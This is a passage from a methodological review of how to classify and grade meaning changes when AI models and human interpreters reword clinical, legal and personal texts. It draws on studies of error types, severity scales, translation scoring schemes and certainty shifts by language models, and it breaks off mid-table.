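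*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of orthodontic advice from five models, shows how misleading such a definition can be. The audit's Tier 1, a severity grade, included a class of error that by definition could occur only in answers without hedging. Tier 1 errors appeared in 1 of 50 hedged answers and 59 of 175 unhedged ones, but the definition produced most of that gap. When the researchers counted only numeric errors, whose definition did not involve hedging, they found them in 1 of 57 hedged answers and 6 of 443 unhedged ones, or about 1 to 2% of each. Seven errors are too few to prove that hedging makes no difference, but the Tier 1 gap is not evidence that hedged answers are safer.

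### Psychiatrists' notes rewritten by GPT-3.5

The most detailed set of error types for AI rewording in medicine comes from a German psychiatric outpatient service. Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, took 63 notes by 19 psychiatrists, translated them into English, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, rewrite each one for the patient. The prompt asked for empathetic, readable language and told the model to include only information and judgements that the note explicitly stated. Three psychiatrists then compared the versions and, without using an existing scheme, sorted the errors into five types:

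- clinical misinterpretation, where a psychiatric term or symptom comes out wrong;
- attribution errors, where an action or quality moves to another person;
- content distortion, such as speculation or added emotion;
- abbreviation and terminology errors;
- structural and syntax errors, where a rearranged sentence obscures the meaning.

This table gives the researchers' own examples the two codes from steps 3 and 4.

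| Original note | Rewording | Type in the study | Form | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No suicidality" | The patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts" | Clinical misinterpretation | Substitution | Scope |
| The patient feels that she sleeps but doesn't look at the clock | She "feels like she doesn't" sleep | Clinical misinterpretation | Substitution | Negation |
| The patient finds it hard to set boundaries with her mother | The patient's father finds it hard | Attribution | Substitution | Who or what |
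| The family doctor is going on holiday | This "may impact their ongoing care" | Content distortion | Editorialising | Cause |
| Escitalopram 20 mg "n3", a package size | 20 mg "three times a day" | Abbreviation and terminology | Substitution | Quantity |
| The urge to self-punish has gone, so no more paracetamol | The same two facts, with no link between them | Structure and syntax | Omission | Cause |

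Four of the six are substitutions, though the study puts them under three headings. The two clinical misinterpretations share little except their subject, since one narrows a claim and the other reverses it. The study's headings are still useful for explaining errors. "Abbreviation" suggests a remedy, such as giving the model a list of local abbreviations, which "substitution" does not. The headings are less useful for counting, because the same error could easily fit two of them. The researchers note that structural errors and content distortion overlap when a model turns bullet points into full sentences.

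The paracetamol case would be the easiest to miss, because every word of the rewording is accurate. The patient had been taking the drug, which is toxic to the liver, as a form of self-harm, and a psychiatrist reading the original would see that stopping was a good sign. The rewording could also describe a patient who had stopped taking a prescribed medicine.

The researchers report no omissions and partly credit their prompt, which stressed keeping the original content. That result depends on how a coder splits the claims. To a psychiatrist, "no suicidality" means no suicidal thoughts, no intention and no suicidal behaviour. A coder who listed these as three claims would find only the first in the rewording and would record two omissions.

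The three psychiatrists' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.64, below the usual minimum of 0.67, and the researchers accept that it was poor. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two coders. The model is also long out of date, so its error counts are no guide to current systems. Translation may have caused some of the errors too, since "n3" is a German packaging code that appeared in an English sentence given to the model. Newer models still make similar types of error. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, found misread context, confused timing, wrong measurements and fabricated claims in notes that newer models had rephrased.

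### Which interpreting errors models also make

The categories of omission, addition and substitution carry over from interpreting to AI almost unchanged. Devaraj and colleagues arrived at the same three independently by examining simplified text, and call them deletion, insertion and substitution. They had workers label each sentence pair separately for each type, because one sentence can contain several errors.

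Additions seem to arise differently from omissions. Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, recorded relatives interpreting for 20 Azeri-speaking patients in two Tehran emergency departments. When the relatives translated the patients' Azeri into Persian, they made 34 additions and 13 omissions. The researchers suggest that interpreters leave a phrase out when they forget it without noticing, and invent something to fill the gap when they do notice, but they did not test this explanation.

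A model can also fill gaps, even though it has the source text as input and doesn't have to remember it in this way. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) describes models rewriting patients' accounts of their illnesses in a more clinical style. The rewrites added details expected in a textbook case, and 34% of the rewrites made from accounts in patients' own voices stated an age the patient had not given. In a sample the researchers audited, each clinically relevant addition took one percentage point off the chance that a model would then answer a medical question correctly.

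Editorialising also carries over, as the remark about the family doctor's holiday shows, and so does answering for the speaker, though with a model there may be no audible question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* includes instructions against writing notes that give a duration the patient never mentioned, or assuming a diagnosis the doctor was still evaluating. In both cases the model supplies an answer that only the patient or the doctor could give. Editorialising and answering for the speaker are kinds of addition or substitution, so a coder should use the more specific name whenever it fits.

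False fluency is the category that changes most when the errors come from a language model instead of an interpreter. A model rarely produces anything as obviously wrong as the interpreter's blood pressure of 100 over 610, and its wrong terms tend to be plausible. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of simplification between English and French, gives an example in which a model changed pneumonia to a urinary tract infection in a sentence on amoxicillin as an alternative treatment. The paper calls this a "semantic inversion", although replacing one infection with another doesn't reverse anything. The model also dropped the opening words "we found that", so one study's result reads like established fact.

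The psychiatric notes contain a similar case, in which "psychotherapy" became "physical therapy". The paper prints the original with "psychotherapy" written out but explains the error as a misreading of "PT", so the model may have seen only the abbreviation. When the output is fluent, a coder cannot tell whether a wrong word came from a gap in the model's vocabulary or from something else. It is simpler to record all such cases as substitutions and use the effect code to record what went wrong.

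Errors about who said something also occur in both settings. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports users' complaints that AI-written notes attribute a carer's statements to the patient, or the reverse. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted this theme from users' comments, so the finding is evidence that the problem exists, but not of how often it occurs.

Interpreters can ask when they don't understand something. The researchers in the psychiatric study ran each note through GPT-3.5 once and gave it no chance to ask questions. A human intermediary unsure about "n3" could have telephoned the clinic. Some AI products let the model ask the user questions. An evaluation should record whether the product under test did so, because guessing is a worse fault when the model could have asked.

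In spoken Arabic, as in English, a speaker can turn a statement into a question by tone alone, so anyone coding the dementia assessment needs the recording as well as the transcript. This problem doesn't arise with written source texts, because the coder reads the same words the model was given. But when the source text is itself a transcript, the model may have to guess at a tone that the page doesn't show.

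Coders in both fields seem to find substitutions hardest to agree on. In the Tehran study, kappa was 0.82 or higher for omissions and additions but 0.58 and 0.69 for mistranslations in the two directions. In Devaraj's study, alpha was 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.20 for substitutions. Neither result is conclusive, because substitutions were rare in Devaraj's sample, which can lower alpha, and the Tehran reviewers counted errors without writing down the words. Two reviewers who each found 34 additions may not have found the same ones. Still, it is easier to see that a phrase is missing than to decide whether a synonym is close enough. Writing down the exact words from both texts lets a team revisit and settle its disagreements.

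### Faithful does not mean word for word

Some researchers object to counting departures from the original. The linguist Cecilia Wadensjö argued in *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998) that an interpreter takes part in the conversation, coordinating the talk as well as translating it. On this view, an interpreter who asks a patient to repeat something, or expands a phrase so the doctor will understand it, is doing the job properly, even though a coder would record an addition. Skilled interpreters also deliberately leave things out, such as a false start or a polite phrase that would sound strange in the other language.

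Official rules can be stricter. Swedish guidelines, for example, tell interpreters to interpret everything that anyone says. Torkpoor and colleagues mostly document the damage done by departures from those guidelines, but they accept that alterations sometimes improve communication. The intensive-care and routine-visit studies also found some helpful alterations.

The objection applies even more strongly to simplification, where the user has asked for different words. *JEBS* (2025), a collection of simplified biomedical terms, sorts legitimate replacements into substitution, explanation, generalisation, exemplification and omission. Substitution, omission and explanation, which is a kind of addition, have the same form as errors in the interpreting studies. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, which evaluates explanations of cancer specialists' recommendations,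 criticises error schemes that count every addition as a hallucination, because patients need explanations that the original lacks. Devaraj and colleagues say they call every change they label an "error", including some that would be acceptable.

A difference in wording alone does not make a rewording faulty, but some changes are faults. The reworded psychiatric note, for example, attributed the daughter's difficulties to her father, which did not help anyone understand the note.

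Interpreting researchers can sometimes ask an interpreter why she left something out. With a model, the coder has better evidence in the instructions that the user gave and the purpose they served. Two questions will settle most cases:

1. Do the instructions, or the evident purpose of the task, call for this difference?
2. If readers relied on the rewording, would everything they then believed or did, on the matters it covers, still have the support of the source text and accurate general knowledge?

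The task permits the difference only if both answers are yes. A summary may omit information from the source text, but it must not leave readers with a false belief that the source text would have corrected.

The reference to general knowledge allows explanations. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) sorts the facts in a simplified text by whether they are on topic and whether they are true, and a useful explanation should be both. In a letter to a patient, it should also add no new facts about the patient. For example, the letter can explain that escitalopram is an antidepressant, but it shouldn't say "You were prescribed escitalopram because you were feeling low" if the note doesn't give the reason.

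The same change can be permissible in one task and not in another. Someone who asks a model to polish a paper has permitted it to improve the sentences, but not to change the argument. *Semantic degradation of scientific text in AI editing*, a mainly theoretical paper, describes AI edits that improve the form of scholarly prose while weakening hedges, widening generalisations and blurring the author's position. A request to polish would allow only the improvement in form.

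Instructions can also conflict. The psychiatrists' prompt required both empathetic language and strict adherence to the note. The model changed the note's "supportive conversation" to a "compassionate" one. The researchers counted this as an error, but the model could hardly have been more empathetic without changing the tone somewhere. A reasonable rule is that the instruction to be empathetic covers how the letter addresses the patient, not what it reports about anyone's feelings. Under that rule, "compassionate" is borderline. The claim that the patient "expressed regret" about a missed appointment is not permitted, because the note records only that the patient apologised. None of the seven effects describes this change well, so it would have to be coded as "other".

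The second question works poorly for very short summaries. If a one-sentence summary of a drug trial leaves out that all the participants were men, the need for brevity explains the omission, but some readers will assume that the result holds for women. Coders who applied the test strictly would fail a great many one-sentence summaries, while coders who applied it loosely would excuse the loss of almost any limitation. A team therefore has to write down which facts a summary for its particular readers must contain before anyone sees the model's output. Otherwise coders will tend to excuse whatever the model left out.

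### A discharge note in five steps

Here is an invented hospital note, which someone has asked a model to rewrite in plain language for the patient:

> Chest X-ray: possible pneumonia, left lung. Creatinine 78 µmol/L, normal. Allergic to penicillin, according to his sister. Doxycycline 100 mg twice daily for 7 days. Repeat X-ray in 6 weeks if cough persists. GP to check whether he has had this year's flu vaccine.

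The model produces this:

> Your X-ray showed pneumonia in your left lung. Your kidney test was normal. You told us that you are allergic to penicillin. Take doxycycline, an antibiotic, 100 mg twice a day for 7 days. You will need another X-ray in 6 weeks. You have not had this year's flu vaccine. The cold weather probably brought this on.

The source text contains six claims. The last row of the table comes from the second pass, which starts from the rewording.

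| Claim and its qualifiers | Rewording | Form | Effect | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia; possible; left lung | Pneumonia in the left lung | Omission | Certainty (stronger) | No |
| Creatinine normal; 78 µmol/L | Kidney test normal | Omission | Quantity | Yes |
| Penicillin allergy; according to his sister | "You told us" | Substitution | Who or what | No |
| Doxycycline; 100 mg; twice daily; 7 days | The same, plus "an antibiotic" | Addition | None | Yes |
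| Repeat X-ray; in 6 weeks; if cough persists | X-ray needed in 6 weeks | Omission | Scope | No |
| Flu vaccine; GP to check whether he has had it | "You have not had" it | Answering for the speaker | Kind of utterance | No |
| (no matching claim) | Cold weather "probably brought this on" | Editorialising | Cause | No |

The three omissions differ in effect, which a count by form alone would miss. Leaving out the creatinine figure does no harm, because "normal" conveys the result and a patient who wanted plain language has no use for the number. Leaving out "possible" turns a suspicion into a diagnosis. Leaving out the condition on the X-ray makes the letter simpler, as the patient wanted, so it might pass the first question. But it fails the second, because a patient who has fully recovered would expect an appointment that the hospital never intended.

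The change in who reported the allergy is harder to judge. The patient will probably know whether he is allergic and may not care who mentioned it, but a doctor who later reads the letter might, because a patient's own account of a reaction is usually better evidence than a relative's. Whether the task permits the change therefore depends on who is likely to read the letter, and the coder should note the assumed reader beside the code.

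Two coders could also disagree about the effect of the X-ray change. One might choose certainty, since an appointment that might happen has become one that will. The table lists it as scope because the note limits when the plan applies but expresses no doubt about it. In such cases, certainty covers how sure the writer is that a claim is true, and scope covers the circumstances in which it holds.

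## Rating how much harm a change could do

Five of the changes in that invented discharge note went beyond what the task allowed, but they could do very different amounts of harm. A patient who wrongly expects another X-ray may make an unnecessary phone call, while one who reads a suspicion as a diagnosis may tell every later doctor that he has had pneumonia. To record such differences, a team can ask raters to judge whether each change could have consequences, yes or no, or to place it on a graded scale. The team can also convert the grades into points and add them up.

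### From yes or no to grades

The 2003 clinic study tested for consequences with yes-or-no questions. Labaf and colleagues also asked for a yes-or-no judgement in Tehran, where raters called about half of all errors "important", most of them mistranslations. Such a test is quick, but it doesn't show a hospital which of its interpreters' important errors to deal with first.

Gany and colleagues used a graded scale in a 2007 study of interpreting methods. Raters judge how far an error could have affected clinical decisions or outcomes, including what the patient understands about the diagnosis, treatment or follow-up. The five grades are clinically insignificant, mildly significant, moderately significant, highly significant and potentially life-threatening. Nápoles and colleagues dropped the last grade because they saw no error that severe. An evaluation of AI rewording should keep it even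 if no error receives it, so that readers know the raters looked for life-threatening errors and found none.

Grades rank errors by severity but don't measure how much worse one grade is than another, so averages can mislead. If insignificant errors score 1, mild 2, moderate 3 and highly significant 4, a visit with one insignificant and one highly significant error averages 2.5. A visit with one mild and one moderate error has the same average, though the first patient was in more danger. Reporting the number of errors at each grade avoids this problem.

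### Discharge instructions in four languages

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) used a graded scale to compare human and machine translation in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They took 34 sets of discharge instructions (the written advice families take home) that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and an AI system each translated all of them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. For grading, the researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words.

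The AI system was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system, meaning a network designed specifically for translating. The hospital had briefly compared it with a large language model, using two instructions per language, and the language staff preferred Azure. The hospital's informatics leaders also feared that a language model would invent content. Because Azure is not a large language model, the results are a poor guide to how a chatbot would have done, but the grading method would suit either.

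Two further translators per language practised on six instruction sets and settled their differences. Each then graded about half the sections without knowing which versions came from the AI. They scored fluency, adequacy, meaning and the severity of errors, all from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The severity scores had these labels and examples:

| Score | Label | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
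| 1 | Harms patient | Take your rescue and controller medicines to keep from getting worse | The instruction is missing |
| 2 | Impairs care | After surgery, expect "changes in sensation" | "Changes in poetry" |
| 3 | Delays care | Call the cardiologist about limping on the leg where the catheter went in | The word for limping is unintelligible |
| 4 | Unclear effect | Call the doctor about "lethargy" | "Excessive sleeping" |
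| 5 | No effect | Call the orthopaedic resident "on-call" at this number | The word "on-call" is missing |

The researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as "clinically impactful". A parent would probably notice that "changes in poetry" is absurd, but still wouldn't learn to expect numbness or tingling. Score 4 is a weak point in the scale because an unclear effect may not be small. The researchers partly addressed this by having two paediatricians agree on a score for errors that translators marked "unsure of clinical impact".

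| Language | Sections with an impactful error: AI | Professional | Instruction sets with an impactful error: AI | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the AI and the professionals each made impactful errors in 10 sections, but the AI's errors were spread over 8 instruction sets and the professionals' over 4. With only 34 sets, that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, a family takes home a whole set, so the share of sets with impactful errors matters more to them than the share of sections.

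The professionals also made many errors, and more than half of their Chinese sets contained an impactful one. Different people graded each language, so the Chinese graders may have been stricter. Comparing AI with professionals within a language is more reliable because the same person graded both versions of each section, although the graders may sometimes have recognised the AI's style.

*Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites a much lower figure from a study that tested GPT-4 and Google Translate on discharge instructions. At most 6% of the Russian sets contained potentially harmful errors. Different systems and languages may explain part of the gap. The Seattle threshold was also broad and included anything that could delay care.

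### Adding up points

The translation industry often goes a step further and turns grades into a score. Its best-known scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, a list of error types with a method for scoring them. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe four levels of severity and the default multiplier for each:

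- **Neutral (0):** a change of preference, or an error that isn't the translator's fault.
- **Minor (1):** limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose.
- **Major (5):** a serious effect on any of these, for example because the meaning has changed significantly.
- **Critical (25):** the whole text is unfit for its purpose, or there is a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

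An evaluator can also give each type of error a weight, so that in a contract, say, a wrong meaning costs more than a clumsy phrase. The score is then

penalty per 1,000 words = 1,000 × sum of (number of errors × type weight × severity multiplier) / number of words.

In the paper's example, a text fails if it has more than 10 penalty points per 1,000 words, so a 1,000-word text with 10 minor errors or 2 major ones would barely pass.

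Suppose two models each simplify a 1,000-word leaflet. The first makes six minor errors and the second makes two major ones. The second model makes a third as many errors, but it scores worse under MQM's default weights, with 10 penalty points to the first model's 6.

Two other schemes, which use different weights, give a third answer: the two leaflets tie if every type of error has a weight of 1 and the errors keep their labels. *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (Prieto Ramos, 2023) sets out a scheme for legal translation in international institutions, with an extra "significant" grade between minor and major. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024) gives the formula the Parliament uses to mark the translations it buys.

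| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Six minor errors | Two major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM default | 1 | 5 | 25 | 6 | 10 |
| Prieto Ramos | 1 | 3 | 5 or disqualified | 6 | 6 |
| European Parliament | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |

These weights are judgments, not values derived from measurements of harm. A multiplier of 5 means someone decided that one large fault is as bad as five small ones, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A team that publishes a weighted score should therefore also publish the number of faults at each grade, so that readers can apply their own weights.

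### Why one critical error should fail a text

Under the default weights, a 1,000-word text with one critical error loses 25 points and fails. A 5,000-word text with the same error and no others loses 5 points per 1,000 words and passes comfortably. The Parliament's formula works the same way. One critical error lowers a 1,500-character sample's score from 100 to zero, but a sample ten times as long would still score 90.

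Dividing by length makes sense for awkward phrases, which annoy readers more when they come close together, but not for a lethal dose, because thousands of accurate words elsewhere don't protect a patient who follows the wrong sentence. According to Lommel and colleagues, many measurement systems therefore fail a text automatically for a single critical error, and Prieto Ramos's scheme allows disqualification. Even for major errors, dividing by length can be too lenient. A large translation buyer quoted by Lommel and colleagues would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation and a seven-page sample for three or four, rather than the seven that dividing by length would require.

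Automatic failure makes the result depend too heavily on one rater's choice between "major" and "critical". Lommel and colleagues report that trained linguists often disagree about the severity of single errors, though they tend to agree about larger samples. They attribute the disagreement to the ambiguity of language, not to poor training. Agreement over a large sample is enough for a buyer judging a translator's usual quality, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one sentence is dangerous. A second rater should therefore review every critical grade, and every major grade that might deserve to be critical.

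### Two tablets every four hours

The recorded painkiller error that Nápoles and colleagues' internists rated highly significant shows how a rater can check a grade. A physician said that a patient could take two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol, an American brand of paracetamol, every 6 hours. The interpreter told her every 4 hours. According to Tylenol, each tablet contains 500 mg, so the most she could take in a day changed as follows:

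- **Physician:** 2 × 500 mg × (24 ÷ 6) = 4,000 mg, or 4 g.
- **Interpreter:** 2 × 500 mg × (24 ÷ 4) = 6,000 mg, or 6 g.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Acetaminophen* (the American name for paracetamol) advises adults to take no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours, because too much can cause liver failure and death. The physician's instruction was already at that limit, and the interpreter's exceeded it by half. The Government of Canada's *Acetaminophen* (2016) gives the same limit as eight extra-strength tablets, whereas the interpreter's version allowed twelve. The current Tylenol label is stricter, with a maximum of six tablets, or 3 g, unless a doctor directs otherwise.

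These totals assume that the patient took every possible dose, including at night. If she slept for eight hours and took a dose on waking and every four hours until bedtime, she would take five doses, or 5 g, which is still too much.

Whether 6 g is dangerous depends on the patient and on how long she keeps taking it. The toxicology paper *Using a decision tree algorithm* defines repeated overdosing in adults as taking, over 48 hours, more than 6 g a day or more than 150 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, whichever is less. An adult over 40 kg would be at the limit, and a lighter one would be over it. The risk is also higher for people who have liver disease or drink three or more alcoholic drinks a day. Hundreds of other medicines contain paracetamol, so a patient could easily add to the dose without realising.

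"Highly significant" seems a fair grade for a healthy adult. For someone with liver disease who followed the instruction for several days, "potentially life-threatening" would be better, but Nápoles and colleagues had removed that grade from their scale.

The patient may not have been harmed. She may have read the label, or felt better after one dose. A guide from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a study of actual harm in six American hospitals. When errors occurred, patients with limited English were more likely than English speakers to be physically harmed. The Seattle researchers graded texts and did not check whether any child was harmed, so their 92% for Somali is the share of sections that could have affected care.

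### Who should rate

Noticing the paracetamol error required knowledge of Spanish, and judging its harm required knowledge of pharmacology. Few raters have both. In Seattle, translators graded the errors and paediatricians saw only the ones the translators were unsure about. This saves clinicians' time, but translators may not recognise that an error is harmful. For instance, "excessive sleeping" scored 4 and so counted as not impactful. A paediatrician might object that a lethargic child can be hard to wake, and that a parent could take "excessive sleeping" for ordinary tiredness. It would be safer for clinicians to also check a random sample of the errors that translators consider harmless.

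When a model rewords a text within one language, an expert can read both versions. One person can then find and code the changes, and a pharmacist or lawyer can grade them without knowing which model made them. A personal message may need its author as a rater, because nobody else knows for certain what the author meant.

Raters should also write one sentence describing who they imagined reading the text, what that person would do and what would follow. Another rater can then dispute a specific prediction, such as "takes twelve tablets a day for a week and damages her liver", which is hard to do when the only record is a score of 4.

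### The reader and the decision

According to *Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, the same error may be critical in one translation project and minor or neutral in another. For example, mistranslating the dose of paracetamol a character takes in a novel would harm nobody.

The form of an error does not reliably show how severe it is. In *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations*, an application registered the wrong tense of a French verb but still produced the correct English, "this should calm him down". When it heard "little one" as "Italy won", it misinterpreted a whole paragraph. Very small errors can be among the most severe. In *Wearable Real‐Time Translation in Rhinology*, a test of live-translation devices at a nose clinic, a device missed the word "not" and reversed an instruction, an error the researchers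 considered clinically severe.

Kokorelias and colleagues sort whole documents and conversations by risk. They class appointment notices as low risk, routine discharge instructions as moderate and discussions of consent as high. These classes can help a hospital decide how much checking to pay for, but they don't limit how severe an error can be. Omitting the sentence about rescue medicines from a discharge instruction got the worst score on the Seattle scale. Even an appointment notice could do serious harm if it gave the wrong date for an operation.

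Deciding which reader to imagine is harder. Almost any error could be disastrous for somebody, so raters who imagine the most vulnerable person possible will rate nearly everything as very harmful. If they imagine an average adult, they will miss harms to patients with liver disease. A sensible compromise is to describe the likely readers before grading, then grade each change by the harm it could do to the most vulnerable of them. A leaflet on paracetamol will reach people who drink heavily, so they belong in the description.

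### Law, science reporting and personal messages

Outside medicine, the worst outcome may be a lost right, a false belief or words that the author never said. Prieto Ramos gives a legal example for each grade:

- **Minor:** a verb does not agree with its subject.
- **Significant:** the first of several references to the date of a legal change gives 2005 instead of 2004.
- **Major:** a definition of organisations run for profit describes them as not for profit.
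- **Critical:** interest of $870,941 becomes $870.94 million.

The wrong date is rated only "significant", partly because the text gives the date more than once. If a tenant's only notice of a deadline contained the same mistake, she could lose the right to appeal.

The table below adapts Gany's five grades to three other kinds of text. The top grade becomes "potentially irreversible", since few errors outside medicine threaten a life but many cause damage that nobody can undo. The examples are invented and nobody has tested the scale, so a team using it would need to check that its raters give the same grades.

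| Grade | Law | Science reporting | Personal message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | A clause has an odd word order | 2,013 participants become "about 2,000" | "Hi" becomes "Hello" |
| Mild | A tenant brings a document she didn't need | Readers think the study took place in the wrong country | A friend arrives an hour early |
| Moderate | She pays a fee she didn't owe and has to reclaim it | Readers think a result in mice holds for people | An apology sounds like an excuse, and the sender has to explain |
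| High | She gives up a deposit she was entitled to | Readers spend their savings on a treatment that failed its trial | "I may resign" becomes "I resign", and the manager accepts |
| Potentially irreversible | She misses the last day to appeal against eviction | Readers stop taking a medicine that prevents strokes | A last message to a dying relative sounds cold |

Harm from science reporting is harder to grade when many people read it. A slightly wrong belief does little harm to any one person, but a million people may hold it, and some of them may vote based on it. It is clearer to grade the harm to a single reader and record the audience size separately.

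In a personal message, the harm often falls on the author. The recipient may do nothing except think less of someone who never wrote the offending words. *Critical error categories and examples*, guidelines on machine translation errors, treats such cases as critical. In one example, the translation of "What is the problem?" adds a crude remark about sex. In another, the translation removes the swearing from an angry demand that someone stop editing the author's page. A translation that kept the swearing in different words had no critical error, because the author had sworn.

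The guidelines put the added remark and the removed swearing in the same class, but in most settings the two changes deserve different grades. Hardly anyone would want a model to add a sexual remark to their message, whereas someone who asks a model to polish an angry message may be glad to lose the swearing, in which case the task permits the change. If nobody asked for the change, the grade depends on what the recipient does next. For example, someone who receives only a mild complaint may go on editing the page.

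## How often AI rewording changes meaning, and in which direction

Published rates of meaning change in AI rewording run from about 2% to 75%. As with the interpreting studies, much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided by. Most of the large measurements track changes in certainty, so they show how often "possible" becomes "definite" but not how often a model leaves out an allergy or changes a dose.

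### Certainty in single sentences

A radiologist noted extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible explanation. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the disease outright. *From 'May' to 'Is'* opens with this case and measures how common such shifts are. If c(x) is how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is

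δ = c(rewording) − c(source text).

Certainty distortion is the share of rewordings that change how certain the text sounds (δ ≠ 0). Its upward part is the share that sound more certain (δ > 0), and its downward part is the share that sound less certain (δ < 0).

The researchers compared the two texts directly rather than scoring c(x) for each one separately. They showed both to a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, without saying which was the original, and asked which sounded more certain. They then swapped the order and asked again, counting no shift if the two answers pointed in opposite directions. The judge's answers matched the consensus of human readers better than the average reader's did.

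Five models reworded 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a marker of uncertainty. The prompts were deliberately simple, like those an ordinary user might write. This table shows the percentage of rewordings that changed a sentence's certainty, and how many raised it for each one that lowered it.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients | Average | Up per down, science | Up per down, X-ray |
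|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38 | 44 | 26 | 13 | 30 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43 | 58 | 31 | 18 | 38 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 75 | 29 | 20 | 43 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60 | 75 | 24 | 27 | 47 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64 | 69 | 38 | 26 | 49 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

News rewriting produced the most shifts. The researchers read the outputs and found that Claude and Gemini tended to use the phrasing of science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the scientists' own "We find".

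These rates include every shift the judge noticed, even slight ones, so they don't measure harm. Changing "suggests" to "shows" in a sentence about what herring eat counts as much as changing a possible tumour to a definite one.

Rates were also much lower in longer texts. The same models paraphrased, simplified or summarised whole documents, and the judge compared each claim it could match. It found shifts in 15% to 25% of claims from 500 academic abstracts, but in only 2% to 5% of sentences from 800 radiology reports. The choice of material may explain part of the drop in radiology, because half of the single sentences contained a marker of uncertainty, whereas full reports were included if they had just one such sentence. The researchers have not yet properly tested this version of the judge against human readers.

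### More often up than down

In most rows of the table, rewording raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as it lowered it. The researchers compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences, so this imbalance is less likely to arise just because heavily hedged sentences have more room to become surer than vaguer. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences and weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

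The researchers then tested larger models on two of the tasks. The downward figures below come from subtracting the upward shifts from the total.

| Model | News: all shifts | News: upward | News: downward | X-ray paraphrase: all shifts | X-ray paraphrase: upward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 9.8% |
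| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% | 27.0% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% | 24.3% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

When GPT-5.4 rewrote findings as news, it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. When it paraphrased X-ray sentences, almost all its shifts strengthened the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse, mostly strengthening claims in news and more often weakening them in radiology. An evaluator who knows a model's usual direction on one task therefore can't assume the same direction on another.

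Instructions helped only partly. The researchers added three instructions to the prompts for the scientific sentences, telling models to keep the meaning, not to add unsupported content and not to change the certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The instruction about certainty also roughly balanced upward and downward shifts. Four in ten rewordings still sounded either more certain or less certain than their source, but a team that measured only the average direction would conclude that the prompt had solved the problem.

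Models normally choose each word partly by chance, but this randomness doesn't explain the distortion either. Under "greedy decoding", where models always choose the most probable word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, and most of the extra shifts were upward.

### Hedges in hospital documents

Du and colleagues tested three models on 1,200 hospital documents containing 9,184 marked pairs of condition and cue. The models wrote either a handover summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. Each task had a basic prompt and a cautionary one, which told the model not to add facts or turn hedged statements into definite ones.

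In the table, "still named" is the share of marked conditions that the researchers found in the output. The other columns are shares of those conditions, and every column except the last is for the basic prompt.

| Model and reader | Still named | Became definite | Certainty kept | Certainty kept, cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient | 33% | 45% | 34% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, clinician | 55% | 42% | 43% | 63% |
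| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient | 47% | 43% | 39% | 46% |
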